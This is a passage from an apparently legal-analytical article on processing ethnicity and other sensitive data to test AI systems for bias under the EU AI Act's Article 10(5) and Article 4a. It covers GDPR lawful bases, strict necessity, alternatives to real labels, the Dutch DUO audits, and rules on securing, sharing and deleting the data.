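The data-set limit is therefore convincing for a system already in use, but much weaker for a test of the finished model before release. A lender that added ethnicity labels to its test data and compared the model's approval rates across ethnic groups would have had a good argument that it was examining testing data for bias. That argument would no longer have worked once the model was deciding on real applicants.

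A provider could have repeated the test when it retrained the model, because the new version would have had new data sets. This would not have helped with systems that keep learning from the cases they handle. Article 15 of the Act requires providers of those systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into them, but Article 10(5) did not refer to that duty. These questions remain under *Article 4a*, which keeps the same link to points (f) and (g) for providers of high-risk systems.

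### Rented and modified systems

The restriction to providers mattered most when one company built a system and another used it. Van Bekkum gives the example of a Greek company that develops a recruitment system and rents it to an employer in the Netherlands. The developer could use sensitive data but knew little about the Dutch applicants. It may not have had the right categories, because ethnicity means different things in different countries. The employer had access to the applicants and the results but was not permitted to collect data on the applicants' ethnic origins.

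The Act requires providers and deployers to exchange some information, but Van Bekkum criticises it for not requiring deployers to work with providers to remove discriminatory effects. The provider's instructions must describe, where appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups of people. The deployer must monitor the system according to those instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and notify the provider or distributor as well as the authorities. But without sensitive data the Dutch employer could hardly have noticed an ethnic gap, so it would often have had nothing to report.

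| Organisation | Could it use Article 10(5)? |
| --- | --- |
| A bank that builds and uses its own mortgage model | Yes, as provider |
| A software company that rents a mortgage model to banks | Yes, as provider, but the banks have the applicants |
| A bank that rents the model and uses it unchanged | No |
| A bank that rents the model and modifies it substantially, or puts its own name on it | Yes, as the new provider |
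| A dating app that builds its own matching system | No, because the system is not high-risk |

Even the bank that built its own model could use the permission only as a provider. Its tests were more informative than the software company's because it knew how it would use the model, but the limit on monitoring still applied.

A deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 if it puts its own name or trademark on the system or substantially modifies it. It also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. Van Bekkum discusses a small insurer that fine-tunes a large company's system, training it further on data about the insurer's own customers. He finds it unclear whether the insurer becomes a provider, and writes that the Act does not define a substantial modification.

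Under Article 3(23), a modification is substantial if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" (the check that a high-risk system must pass before release) and also affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. If the original developer planned in that assessment for customers to fine-tune the system, the insurer normally remains a deployer. If the developer did not, the new training data could affect compliance with Article 10, and the insurer would probably become the provider. The definition does not specify how much fine-tuning it takes to affect compliance.

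The insurer could have relied on Article 10(5) by becoming a provider, but it would then have had to take on all of a provider's duties, including technical documentation, a quality management system, a new conformity assessment and, where the Act requires it, registration. The original developer would no longer have counted as the provider of that system, though in most cases it would have had to give the insurer information and technical access.

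### Why the provider also needed a lawful basis

The provider needs both an exception to the ban in Article 9 GDPR and one of the six lawful bases in Article 6. Both articles use the phrase "public interest", and Mason Hayes & Curran warn that a provider must consider it separately under each. The AI Act's preamble declared bias detection in high-risk systems a matter of substantial public interest for the purposes of Article 9 GDPR, but did not name a basis under Article 6.

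Two of the GDPR's six legal bases, performing a contract and protecting someone's vital interests, hardly fit bias testing. Of the other four, consent is the least useful because the consent applicants give a bank is often invalid. A provider that did obtain valid explicit consent would already have had an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR, so it would not have needed Article 10(5) for the people who agreed.

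Van Bekkum regards legal obligation as the most plausible basis. A company that tests for bias voluntarily cannot use it, but Article 10(2) obliges providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. Private companies can use this basis as well as public bodies, and banks already do so when they process personal data for legally required fraud detection. But the obligation must be definite enough to show what processing it requires. Van Bekkum calls the duty in Article 10(2) concrete but also complains that the article does not make clear which biases providers must address. A provider might therefore have had to explain why the duty required it to test for bias based on religion, for example, as well as ethnicity.

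The AI Omnibus postponed the duty but not the permission, which makes this basis harder to use for now, because a provider can hardly rely on an obligation that does not yet apply to it. The European Union states in the preamble to the Omnibus that providers should be able to test lawfully while they prepare for the duty, but it does not name a lawful basis. Article 4a expressly creates no obligation to test for the other organisations it covers, so they cannot derive this basis from it.

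A task in the public interest is a natural legal basis for a public authority that builds its own system, but a doubtful one for companies. Mason Hayes & Curran cite guidance from the British data protection authority that this basis is likely to be relevant only to public authorities using AI to deliver public services. Under the Spanish authority's guidance, private organisations cannot rely on it unless a law provides for this. Van Bekkum also considers it unclear whether private organisations can use this basis, since they always have private interests as well.

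Companies can rely on their legitimate interests as a legal basis, which public authorities cannot do for their official tasks. Van Bekkum cites a 2024 Court of Justice judgment, in a case brought by the Dutch tennis association, to argue that protecting fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, is a legitimate interest. The provider must still weigh this interest against those of the people whose data it processes. It must also inform them, give them a chance to object and consider whether they could reasonably have expected the processing. A mortgage applicant may not expect the developer of the bank's software to analyse her ethnic origin, and the developer may find it hard to inform her if it has no contact with her.

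Objections also affect the quality of the test. Under consent, the data include only people who agree, while under legitimate interests they include everyone except those who object, which usually leaves out fewer people. But if members of the minority or rejected applicants object more often than others, the remaining data can mislead in the same way as the consent figures in the earlier mortgage example.

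### Using data and treating groups differently

Article 10(5) lifted a ban in data protection law. Discrimination law governs whether a provider could then treat people differently because of what the data revealed. The word "correction" can obscure this distinction, because some correction methods favour one group over another.

EU law calls such favourable treatment positive action when it aims to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected characteristic. It allows positive action within limits, which the Court of Justice developed mainly in cases about jobs for women. In *Kalanke* (1995), the court rejected a Bremen rule that automatically gave women priority over equally qualified men where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that allowed an employer to choose a man for reasons specific to him.

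*Processing special categories of personal data* (2025) examines whether Article 10(5) was a positive action measure under EU and Spanish law, and compares it with the limits that the Court of Justice and the Spanish Constitutional Court have set in gender cases. The permission to test seems better described as a way to enforce equal treatment than as positive action, because collecting data and measuring a gap gives nobody a job or a loan. A lender that finds a 15-point difference in approval rates has not yet treated any applicant better or worse than another. There is still some case for calling it positive action, since the paragraph let providers sort people by protected characteristics in order to protect them from discrimination.

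Correction is more difficult, and its legality depends on the method. If the lender discovers that a criterion disadvantages the minority without good reason, it needs no special justification to drop the criterion for everyone. If it lowers the cut-off score for minority applicants, two people with the same score can receive different decisions because of their ethnicity. Article 10(5) did not permit that difference in treatment. The lender would have needed a separate justification under the rules on positive action, and an automatic bonus for every minority applicant resembles the kind of rule the court rejected in *Kalanke*.

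Separate cut-offs would also have exceeded the data permission. They constantly need new ethnicity labels, which is hard to reconcile with a permission that did not cover monitoring and required providers to delete the data once they had corrected the bias.

Reweighing falls between these cases, because it uses ethnicity only in training and the finished model can apply the same rules to every applicant. Article 10(5) covered this use of the data fairly clearly, because reweighing changes the training data to mitigate a bias. Its status in discrimination law is less certain, because the lender would have chosen the weights to raise the minority's approval rate. Some majority applicants could lose a loan as a result, even though the model would have treated a minority applicant with the same details the same way.

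## The strict necessity test and the duty to try other data first

Article 10(5) allowed providers to use sensitive data only as far as this was "strictly necessary". Condition (a) also required them to establish that they could not detect and correct bias effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data". Article 4a contains both requirements, with the same wording for condition (a). A lender that wants to record its applicants' ethnicity must therefore explain why it cannot find the bias in some other way.

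### What the Court of Justice means by strict necessity

The test comes from case law on the right to data protection, and van Bekkum explains it through two judgments. In *Schecke* (2010), the Court of Justice reviewed EU rules under which governments published online the names of everyone who received certain farm subsidies, with the amounts. The Court accepted that taxpayers should be able to see where their money goes, but it annulled the rules for individuals because the legislature could have chosen measures that "affect less adversely the fundamental rights of natural persons" and still serve the aim. For example, it could have limited publication to people who received aid often or in large amounts.

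*Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) concerned a directive that made telecom companies store data about practically everyone's calls and messages for six months to two years. The Court declared the directive invalid because the legislature had not "precisely circumscribed" the intrusion. The directive covered people with no link to serious crime, and its storage period did not depend on how useful the data were.

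Strict necessity thus requires that the developer define precisely what it wants to achieve and that no less intrusive measure can achieve it. Both judgments were about legislation, but van Bekkum applies them to developers because the permission builds on the GDPR, which gives effect to the same right. He expects the test to be hard to meet. A developer can measure a gap exactly, but no mature method exists for preventing discrimination, so it is hard to say precisely what the data are for.

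The test doesn't require developers to accept a substitute that would miss the bias. In *Schecke*, the Court considered only alternatives that would still contribute effectively to the aim, and condition (a) likewise bars the use of sensitive data only if other data can do the job "effectively". But most substitutes work to some extent, and the AI Act does not specify how much error makes one ineffective.

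### Five questions for the developer

The developer should name the decision and the disadvantage it suspects, because "checking for fairness" is too vague. What counts as a disadvantage depends on the context. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens points out that being selected is an advantage in recruitment and a disadvantage in a fraud check. The developer also needs the right comparison. To find out whether a fraud system for small businesses disadvantages owners of a particular origin, the College would compare their businesses with others in the same sector, not with all small businesses in the country.

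A lender that suspects an ethnic gap has no reason to ask about religion or health. It should also use no more ethnic categories than it needs, though categories that are too broad can hide a gap.

Van Bekkum argues that providers must specify which technique they will use and why it needs sensitive data. Comparing approval rates, for example, requires only each person's group and the decision, which is far less data than a method such as separate cut-offs requires. Strict necessity also requires providers to consider alternatives that involve no data at all. If the lender can drop a suspicious variable with little loss, it may not need to establish whether that variable is a proxy for ethnicity.

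Van Bekkum suggests testing on a subsample, and mentions power analysis as a way to find the smallest sufficient size. At the usual 5% significance level, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap about 2.8 times its standard error (the square root in the earlier formula for the margin of error). If the lender draws applicants at random and one in ten belongs to the minority, it needs about 960 applicants for that 80% chance of detecting a gap between approval rates of 60% and 45%, and about 8,600 for a gap between 60% and 55%.

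A sample can also be too small to detect the gap, as Ferrara warns, so the smallest sample is not always the least intrusive choice. A lender that collects the ethnicity of 200 people to look for a five-point gap has intruded on their privacy and probably still won't be able to tell whether the gap exists.

The strict necessity test also applies to how long a developer keeps the data, because longer storage increases the risk that someone gains unlawful access to them. A developer would find it hard to justify collecting ethnicity data a year before the model is ready for testing.

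Once it has answered these questions, the developer can judge whether other data would be enough. Ruohonen (2024), in *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations*, infers from condition (a) that developers should consider alternatives as early as training. A developer that has tried no alternatives will have trouble explaining why they would not work, although the condition does not expressly require a failed experiment with each one.

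### Anonymised data

To test a mortgage model on anonymised data, the lender needs records that contain both ethnicity and the attributes the model uses, but that nobody can reasonably trace to a person. This is difficult because an exact income, occupation, postcode and date of birth may together identify someone even without a name. The lender can replace incomes with bands and postcodes with regions, but the model may then decide differently. If the lender suspects that postcode is a proxy for ethnicity, replacing it with a region removes the attribute it wants to test.

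Anonymising data counts as processing, so a lender with identifiable ethnicity records needs an exception to the ban before it can anonymise them. Anonymisation works better when another organisation already holds the data lawfully. Van Bekkum thinks a provider may still receive anonymised data from bodies such as national statistics offices.

In *Fairness versus Privacy*, Sebastiaan Berendsen and Emma Beauxis-Aussalet describe a variant in which a trusted third party keeps the sensitive data, runs the bias analysis and shares only the results. To compare approval rates, the lender needs only a table of approvals and refusals for each group, not individual records. According to the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the national statistics office can carry out such research in some cases. A private lender would have to find a body that holds ethnicity data on the same applicants and is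 willing to run the analysis.

### Official statistics by area

Comparing districts instead of people requires only public statistics. Suppose that 30% of the applicants in district A and 5% of those in district B belong to the minority, and that the system approves 60% of majority and 45% of minority applicants in both. The overall approval rate is 55.5% in A and 59.25% in B. The gap between the districts is

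(0.30 − 0.05) × 15 = 3.75 percentage points,

a quarter of the gap between the groups. The lender could divide by 0.25 to recover the true figure, but only if the districts differ in nothing else that matters. If the system treated both groups alike, and lower incomes reduced everyone's chances in district A by 3.75 points, the gap between the districts would be the same. The lender could not tell which explanation was right.

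A second error arises when the statistics cover a different group of people from the one the system assesses. In the real case behind van Bekkum's student-grant example, the Dutch Education Executive Agency (DUO) used a risk score from 2012 to 2023 to help choose which students to check for wrongly claiming the higher grant for living away from home. Van Bekkum notes that public ethnicity statistics by postcode would probably have been unsuitable for testing the score, because they describe the general population rather than students with a grant.

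The consultancy PwC examined the checks using postcode-level migration statistics on students living away from home, which were a closer match. It still could not establish with full certainty that DUO had treated like cases alike, according to *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms for bias.

The area data did provide a warning. In a statement quoted in Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted*, the Dutch education ministry acknowledged that students in neighbourhoods with many residents with a migration background were more likely to receive a home visit. So were students with traditionally non-Dutch-sounding surnames.

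### Labels inferred from names

Surnames can also be used to label each person by likely ethnicity. Software looks up how common a surname is in each ethnic group, sometimes combines this with the person's address, and estimates the probability that the person belongs to each group.

Wrong labels usually make the gap look smaller. Suppose the software correctly labels 70% of the lender's 1,000 minority applicants and 95% of its 9,000 majority applicants. It labels 1,150 people as minority, of whom 700 (61%) are. Of the 8,850 people it labels as majority, 300 (3.4%) belong to the minority. If the errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions, the measured gap is (0.609 − 0.034) × 15 = 8.6 points instead of 15.

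The lender could correct for this if it knew the error rates, but to measure them it needs the true ethnicity of at least some applicants. Van Bekkum objects similarly to a method presented as generating group labels without sensitive data, because its developers would probably still need such data to check the labels. The errors may also be related to the lender's decisions. Minority applicants with a majority-sounding surname, for instance from a mixed marriage, may have different incomes from other minority applicants. The measured gap could then be either too large or too small.

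It is also unclear what such a label measures. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a single criterion cannot determine ethnic origin, which depends on several factors, some objective and some subjective. A surname is a single criterion. Van Bekkum reports a long debate about whether people should state their own ethnicity or whether organisations may assign it by fixed criteria, and considers both approaches compatible with human rights.

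The inferred label can itself be sensitive data. In *OT* (2022), a Lithuanian case, the Court held that publishing the name of an official's spouse or partner is processing sensitive data, because the name can indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated customers' online orders of pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though the medicines were only probably for the customers themselves. An ethnicity label that is only 61% likely to be right could therefore fall under the ban.

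If it does, inferred labels can't serve as a substitute under condition (a), because the lender needs the same permission to create them. They might still count as a less intrusive way of using sensitive data, since nobody has to answer a question about their origins. But people may object more to having their origins guessed in secret than to being asked, especially if the guess is wrong.

### Labels inferred from faces

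Inferring ethnicity from photographs may also breach the AI Act itself. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) has banned systems that categorise people individually based on biometric data, such as facial images, to infer traits including race, religious beliefs and sexual orientation. Article 4a lifts a ban in data protection law, but not the AI Act's own prohibitions.

The prohibition does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data sets. A developer of face recognition software could argue that it may label its training images by skin colour or ethnicity to check whether they represent everyone. A bank that runs its customers' passport photographs through an ethnicity classifier has a much weaker argument, because it categorises individual customers to test a model that has nothing to do with faces. The provision lists "race" but not ethnic origin, though a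 bank would take a considerable risk by relying on that difference.

### Synthetic data

A developer makes synthetic data by training a generator on real records. The generator learns how attributes relate, for instance how income varies with age and postcode, and then produces records of people who do not exist. If it has learned these relations well, the developer can run its own model on the artificial records and compare the results by group.

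However, the generator needs real records that include ethnicity to learn how ethnicity relates to everything else. Van Bekkum therefore considers the permission useful for making synthetic data as well. The lender could instead add ethnicity to its existing records at random, in proportions taken from public statistics, but the test would then measure the lender's assumptions about how ethnicity relates to income, housing and employment, and could miss the proxy the lender is looking for.

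Synthetic data can also give a false impression of precision. Suppose the lender has real records for 50 minority applicants, of whom 45% received a loan, and generates 5,000 artificial records from them. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 14 points for the 50 real applicants and about 1.4 points for the 5,000 artificial ones. But the lender knows no more about the minority than before, so the true margin is still at least 14 points.

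Legal writers disagree about whether synthetic data are personal data. Ruohonen treats them as non-personal, so the GDPR does not apply. Van Bekkum thinks it depends on whether someone can link them to an individual, although he notes that the AI Act twice mentions synthetic and anonymised data together as if they had the same status. Van Bekkum's position seems safer, because a generator trained on few records may reproduce an unusual person's record almost exactly, and members of small minorities are the most likely to have unusual records.

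The results of *Where to Intervene?* suggest that synthetic data suit some methods of correcting bias better than others. The most defensible use of synthetic data may be to limit how long a developer needs the real records. The developer could collect a small representative sample, build and check the generator, delete the sample, and use the synthetic records for later tests.

### Searching for disadvantaged groups without labels

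Some methods search for disadvantaged groups without using data on anyone's ethnicity. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) tested one such method on DUO's risk score, using data on 214,599 students who received the grant in 2014.

DUO used fixed rules to calculate the score, which ranged from 0 to 180. Students scored higher if they were in vocational education, were younger or lived closer to their parents. Those with 60 points or more counted as high risk. The researchers gave their tool the same three attributes and whether each student was high risk, but no data on migration background.

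The tool first puts all students in one cluster. It then repeatedly splits in two the cluster where the chosen outcome varies most, grouping students with similar attributes together. It stops when further splits would make the clusters smaller than a set minimum.

A search for the worst-off cluster will always find one, even in random data. The researchers therefore formed the clusters on 80% of the data and tested the differences on the other 20%, with a stricter significance threshold to allow for the number of comparisons. In their tests, this combination prevented the tool from reporting differences that did not exist.

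The tool found three clusters, and the differences between them were significant at the 0.1% level. The researchers then used group figures from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European migration background.

| Cluster | Students | High risk | Estimated non-European background | Typical members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
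| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | University students living far from their parents |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | Students in higher professional education |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | Vocational students living near their parents |

The cluster with the most high-risk students also had by far the largest share with a non-European background, so the search correctly suggested where to look for bias. But the test was easy, because DUO's score depended entirely on the three attributes that the tool used to form the clusters. The tool therefore largely reproduced the scoring rules. Algorithm Audit counts it in the method's favour that the tool was not given these rules. A model with hundreds of inputs would be a harder test.

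The result also depends on the settings. In an earlier run on the same students, Algorithm Audit set a minimum cluster size of 25,000. The worst-off cluster then had 27,196 students, all at one level of vocational education, and 53% of them were high risk.

Without the figures from Statistics Netherlands, an auditor would have learned that DUO's score singled out vocational students who lived near their parents. The auditor might have suspected an ethnic pattern but could not have confirmed it. Holstege and colleagues say that the tool cannot establish discrimination and is a starting point for human experts. A search that finds nothing is even less informative, because a minority spread evenly across the clusters can be worse off within each one without the tool detecting it.

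### What the two audits of DUO show

Algorithm Audit examined DUO's checks twice, first without data on students' origins and then with group data. After DUO scored the students, officials went through them in order of risk and decided by hand whom to check, following work instructions.

The first report, *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing bias"), reached the Dutch parliament on 1 March 2024. It tested whether officials selected students from particular education, age or distance categories more often than their risk scores would predict. The test could reveal uneven treatment of, for example, vocational students, but not of students with a migration background. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that at this stage there were no hard figures on migration background, only surnames and estimates. The government nevertheless apologised for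 indirect discrimination on the day the report came out.

For the follow-up, DUO gave its records to Statistics Netherlands, which produced figures on where the students and their parents were born. On 6 May 2024, Statistics Netherlands provided counts for 1,401 groups, covering more than 300,000 grant recipients. It rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld figures for groups of fewer than ten people. The auditors did not receive any individual student's origin.

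In 2014, students with a non-European migration background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be scored as high risk, but officials were 6.2 times as likely to select them for a check. They were also 3.0 times as likely to receive a home visit that found no misuse. Even among high-risk students, officials were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit found no sign that prejudiced officials caused this. It mentions the work instructions, such as a rule that excluded student houses from home visits, as a possible cause.

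The group data also explained how the score worked as a proxy. At the lowest levels of vocational education, 63.3% of the 2014 grant recipients had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at university. Age had the opposite effect, because the score penalised younger students and those with a non-European background were older on average. This did not cancel out the effects of education and distance.

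In 2019, children of non-European migrants who were themselves born in the Netherlands were still overrepresented among high-risk students, much as in 2014. A test that put all students with a non-European background in a single category would have missed this, because that group as a whole was only 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be high risk. Many in the group were born outside Europe and had parents whose address DUO did not know, so their risk was recorded as "unknown".

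Judging by the audits, condition (a) can be a real obstacle for a public body. DUO's system predated the AI Act's rules and may have been too simple to count as an AI system. But if the permission had applied, DUO could hardly have argued that it needed each student's ethnicity to measure the gap, because a statistics office could measure it for every step without sharing those data with DUO.

Group data were even enough to test a correction. DUO's attributes had 180 possible combinations, and students with the same combination received the same score. With a table of students' origins for each combination, DUO could have calculated how almost any new scoring rule would affect the groups.

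This does not work for complex models. Twenty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a million combinations, but only 248,650 students received the grant in 2014. Almost every group would therefore have fewer than ten members, and the statistics office would withhold the figures. The office could still report the overall gap, but the developer could not use the table to find which combination of attributes caused it. Reweighing would also be impossible, because it requires a label for each training record. A developer of a complex model therefore has a better case for using sensitive data to correct a bias than to detect it.

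The group data had gaps even for detection. Statistics Netherlands counts students as Dutch if they and both their parents were born in the Netherlands, so Algorithm Audit could not examine how migrants' grandchildren were treated. It also could not establish whether misuse was more common in one group, because DUO had mainly found misuse among the people it checked, and its random sample was too small.

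Timing may also matter. The Dutch government said that the data from Statistics Netherlands were not available to PwC within the period of its study. The AI Act does not say whether other data count as a substitute if the developer cannot get them in time. It seems reasonable to say that a developer cannot "effectively" detect and correct bias with data it cannot obtain. A developer that asks people for their ethnicity only because it is cheaper has a weaker excuse.

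### The written justification

Condition (f) required the provider to record why it was strictly necessary to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, and why other data could not achieve this. Article 4a keeps this requirement. The provider must add these reasons to the processing records the GDPR already requires, which include the purposes of processing, the categories of personal data and, where possible, the planned deletion dates.

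Van Bekkum reads this together with the GDPR's accountability principle, under which organisations must be able to demonstrate compliance. On his reading, the developer must state in the record exactly what the data are for, show that it really needs them and explain why no less intrusive method would work. Condition (f) sets no deadline for writing the record. But strict necessity is a condition for using the data, so the developer should write down its reasons before it collects any, and update them if the test changes.

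For the lender, a sufficient record might contain the following.

| Subject | Possible entry |
| --- | --- |
| Bias | The mortgage model may approve fewer applicants from an ethnic minority. A comparison of districts suggests a gap of about 15 points. |
| Groups | Two categories of ethnic origin, and no data on religion or health. |
| Measure | The difference in approval rates in the test data, calculated before release. |
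| Number of records | 960 applicants chosen at random, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point gap. |
| Duration | Until the lender has completed the test and any correction, with a fixed final date. |
| Anonymised data | The statistics office cannot link its data to these applicants. |
| Statistics by area | They cannot separate the effect of ethnicity from that of income. |
| Inferred labels | They would be sensitive data too, and the software misses 30% of minority applicants. |
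| Synthetic data | The lender has no real records with ethnicity from which to generate them. |
| Cluster search | It found a disadvantaged group of tenants but could not show whether ethnicity played a part. |

The entries on other data will probably matter most if a data protection authority asks to see the record. The lender should be able to support them, for example with the statistics office's reply or the results of the cluster search. Merely stating that synthetic data are unsuitable would probably not be enough, because condition (f) requires the reasons.

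## Rules on securing, sharing and deleting the data

Once the lender has recorded why it needs its applicants' ethnicity, conditions (b) to (e) govern how it handles their answers. Article 10(5) contained all four, and Article 4a repeats them almost word for word. Van Bekkum notes that they overlap with the data protection principles in the GDPR, which apply anyway. But each condition is stricter than the GDPR in at least one respect.

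| Condition | Related GDPR principle | What the condition adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (b) Technical limits on re-use, state-of-the-art security, pseudonymisation | Purpose limitation, confidentiality | Pseudonymisation is compulsory, and a written policy against re-use is not enough |
| (c) Strict and documented access for authorised persons only | Confidentiality, accountability | A record of access, and a duty of confidentiality for everyone who has it |
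| (d) No transmission to other parties or access by them | Confidentiality | A ban on sharing, which the GDPR otherwise allows on certain grounds |
| (e) Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends | Storage limitation | Correction triggers deletion, even if the retention period has not ended |

The GDPR sometimes lets an organisation re-use data for a new purpose that is compatible with the original one. Condition (b) requires technical barriers to re-use, so the lender can't rely on telling its marketing department not to use the ethnicity data. It could keep the data on a server that the department can't reach and from which nobody can export individual records. The GDPR also lets organisations consider cost when they choose security measures, whereas condition (b) requires "state-of-the-art" measures and doesn't mention cost. The AI Act doesn't define "state-of-the-art",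 but it presumably means the best methods in established use, not every technique in a research paper.

Under condition (c), the lender has to decide who needs access and be able to show who had it. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to draw up a checklist for developers. Its questions cover who is authorised, whether access depends on a person's role, and whether the provider keeps access logs. A password shared by the whole team would fail such a check, because the lender could not tell from the log who had used it.

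### One data set from collection to deletion

Suppose the lender tests a new model before release on the 960 randomly chosen applicants it needs to detect a 15-point gap. It has already decided on their loans, and now writes to them to explain the test and ask for their ethnic origin. Article 4a lifts the ban on holding this data but doesn't oblige anyone to provide it. This example assumes that everyone does.

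The answers go to a server separate from the customer database. Each applicant gets a random code. One table on the server matches the codes to ethnic groups, and another matches them to the model's decisions. The key that links codes to customers stays with the legal department on a different system, so the lender can still find and remove the data of someone who objects.

The analysts do not need the application forms, because the lender can run the model on the complete forms elsewhere and copy only the decisions to the server. Running the model before removing data matters. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits on two American data sets and found that leaving out attributes did no harm if the auditor received the model's decisions with the records. But if the auditor had to run the model on the reduced records, the results could become unreliable. In the health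 insurance data, this happened after removing only two or three of the least important attributes.

An analyst now runs a script that joins the two tables and returns four numbers, the approvals and refusals for each group. The model approved 43 of the 96 minority applicants (45%) and 518 of the 864 majority applicants (60%). The gap is about 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10.5, so the lender can be fairly confident that a gap exists but not of its size. The server records who ran the script, when, and on which tables. This log should not contain anyone's ethnicity, because the lender will keep it after deleting the data.

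The lender then compares several models on the same server, chooses one with a smaller gap and checks it. If the lender used reweighing instead, the weights would also have to stay on the server, since they reveal ethnicity. Finally, the lender deletes the ethnicity labels, the key, any temporary files and the backups, which are easy to forget because many systems make them automatically. It keeps the counts, the script, the access log and its written justification.

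### Who counts as an "other party"

Under condition (d), nobody may transmit or transfer the data to "other parties" or let them gain access. Neither Article 4a nor the preamble to the AI Omnibus defines the term. The GDPR has a similar term, "third party", which excludes processors, meaning organisations that handle personal data for someone else and on their instructions. A cloud company that hosts the lender's server is normally a processor. The lender may therefore use the cloud company if "other parties" means the same as "third parties", but not if it means everyone except the lender.

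The GDPR reading seems more convincing than the literal one. Article 4a applies in addition to the GDPR, which already requires contracts that bind processors to follow instructions and keep data confidential. Condition (c) also refers to "authorised persons", not employees. And the literal reading would force small companies to run their own servers, which may be less secure than a specialist's. The literal reading does have some support, since the legislature could have used the GDPR's term but chose another, and the permission applies only "exceptionally", which favours a strict reading.

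The lender can reduce the legal risk by encrypting the labels and keeping the encryption key itself, so that the host cannot read what it stores. This would not fully satisfy the literal reading, because the lender still transfers the data and normally has to decrypt them to calculate anything. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary of an opinion from January 2026, mentions forthcoming guidelines by the European Data Protection Board and the Commission on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact. Those guidelines would be a good place to settle the question.

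An outside auditor whom the lender hires and instructs can be a processor, and the GDPR reading would allow this auditor access to the data. A fully independent auditor decides what to examine and how, which makes it a third party under the GDPR and an "other party" on either reading. Independent auditors therefore have the weakest claim to see the data, although their findings would be the most credible. They also cannot rely on Article 4a themselves, because it covers only providers and deployers.

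An independent auditor could still write the script, let the lender's staff run it and receive only the counts. Those counts can be enough to show a gap. Zaccour and colleagues describe how the College voor de Rechten van de Mens investigated a Dutch system for detecting childcare benefit fraud in 2021, using only tables of the system's decisions by group. Its analysis later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in proceedings against the government. But an auditor who has only such tables can do little to find out why a gap exists, and has to trust the organisation's own labels. Zaccour and colleagues argue that such tables should complement access to individual records, not replace it.

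On either reading, deployers may not receive the data if they would use it for their own purposes. Van Bekkum likewise concludes that a developer may not share the data with deployers. The ban now also covers sharing by deployers. For example, a bank that rents a mortgage model and collects ethnicity data under Article 4a may not give that data to the software company for its own tests. On the GDPR reading, the bank could hire the company as a processor to run the test on the bank's behalf.

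Condition (d) restricts a provider from passing the data on but not from receiving them. Van Bekkum suggests that a trusted third party that already stores the data could perhaps share them with the provider, which would then not have to ask people directly. The third party would need an exception to the GDPR's ban other than Article 4a, because if it relied on Article 4a, condition (d) would forbid the transfer.

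### When a bias counts as corrected

Van Bekkum describes condition (e) as a fairly literal restatement of the GDPR's storage limitation principle. But he notes that the GDPR lets a provider keep data for another compatible purpose, and condition (e) has no such exception.

The lender can only know that it has corrected a bias by testing the corrected model, so it should be able to keep the labels until that test is done. It needs to decide in advance what result would be good enough. It can't wait for proof that the gap is zero, because with 960 applicants the margin of error remains around 10 points. If it finds no bias, the end of the retention period is the only fixed deadline for deleting the labels, but it should still delete them promptly because they are no longer strictly necessary.

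The deletion rule is harder to apply when a model is retrained. Suppose the lender corrects the model in March, deletes the labels and retrains the model on new applications in September. The bias may have returned, and the lender has no labels to check with. It could have kept them by treating every future version as part of one correction, but then a bias in a regularly updated model would never count as corrected. The better reading is that each correction ends when that version of the model passes its test, and that the lender must collect new data for the next version.

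This means asking another 960 people about their ethnicity each time, which is expensive and arguably worse for privacy than keeping one set of answers. But it has a statistical advantage, because a developer that keeps adjusting its models to the same 960 people may end up with a model that treats those people equally and others less so, much like the neural networks that looked fairer on their training data than on new people.

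### Checking a result after deletion

Anyone who has the four counts can recalculate the gap and its margin of error. But the counts don't show whether the lender recorded people's ethnicity correctly or left some applicants out. They also can't be used to test anything new, such as whether the gap disappears among applicants with similar incomes. Before deleting the data, the lender should therefore have a second analyst repeat the test, and calculate any further comparisons it may need. It can also keep a digital fingerprint of the data set, a short code calculated from the file, to check whether a copy found later matches the original.

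The results of Zaccour and colleagues count strongly against using a synthetic copy to preserve the evidence. The researchers generated artificial records with four methods and measured racial gaps in them. Wherever the real data showed a gap, the synthetic data understated it. Records from one method, PrivBayes, appeared to show equal treatment however large the real gap was. When the real gap was large, fewer than 1% of the results from any method fell within the 95% confidence interval from the real data. These findings also weaken the case for deleting a real sample and running later tests on synthetic records.

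Deletion may also cause problems in a dispute. An applicant who sues two years later may ask for evidence that the lender no longer has, and the lender may want the same data to defend itself. The European Union also gave the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, the power to order companies it supervises to keep data that the Office needs to assess compliance. An order covering ethnicity labels due for deletion would conflict with condition (e). A specific order would presumably take priority, but it could not recover data the company had already deleted.

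### Trusted third parties and encrypted computation

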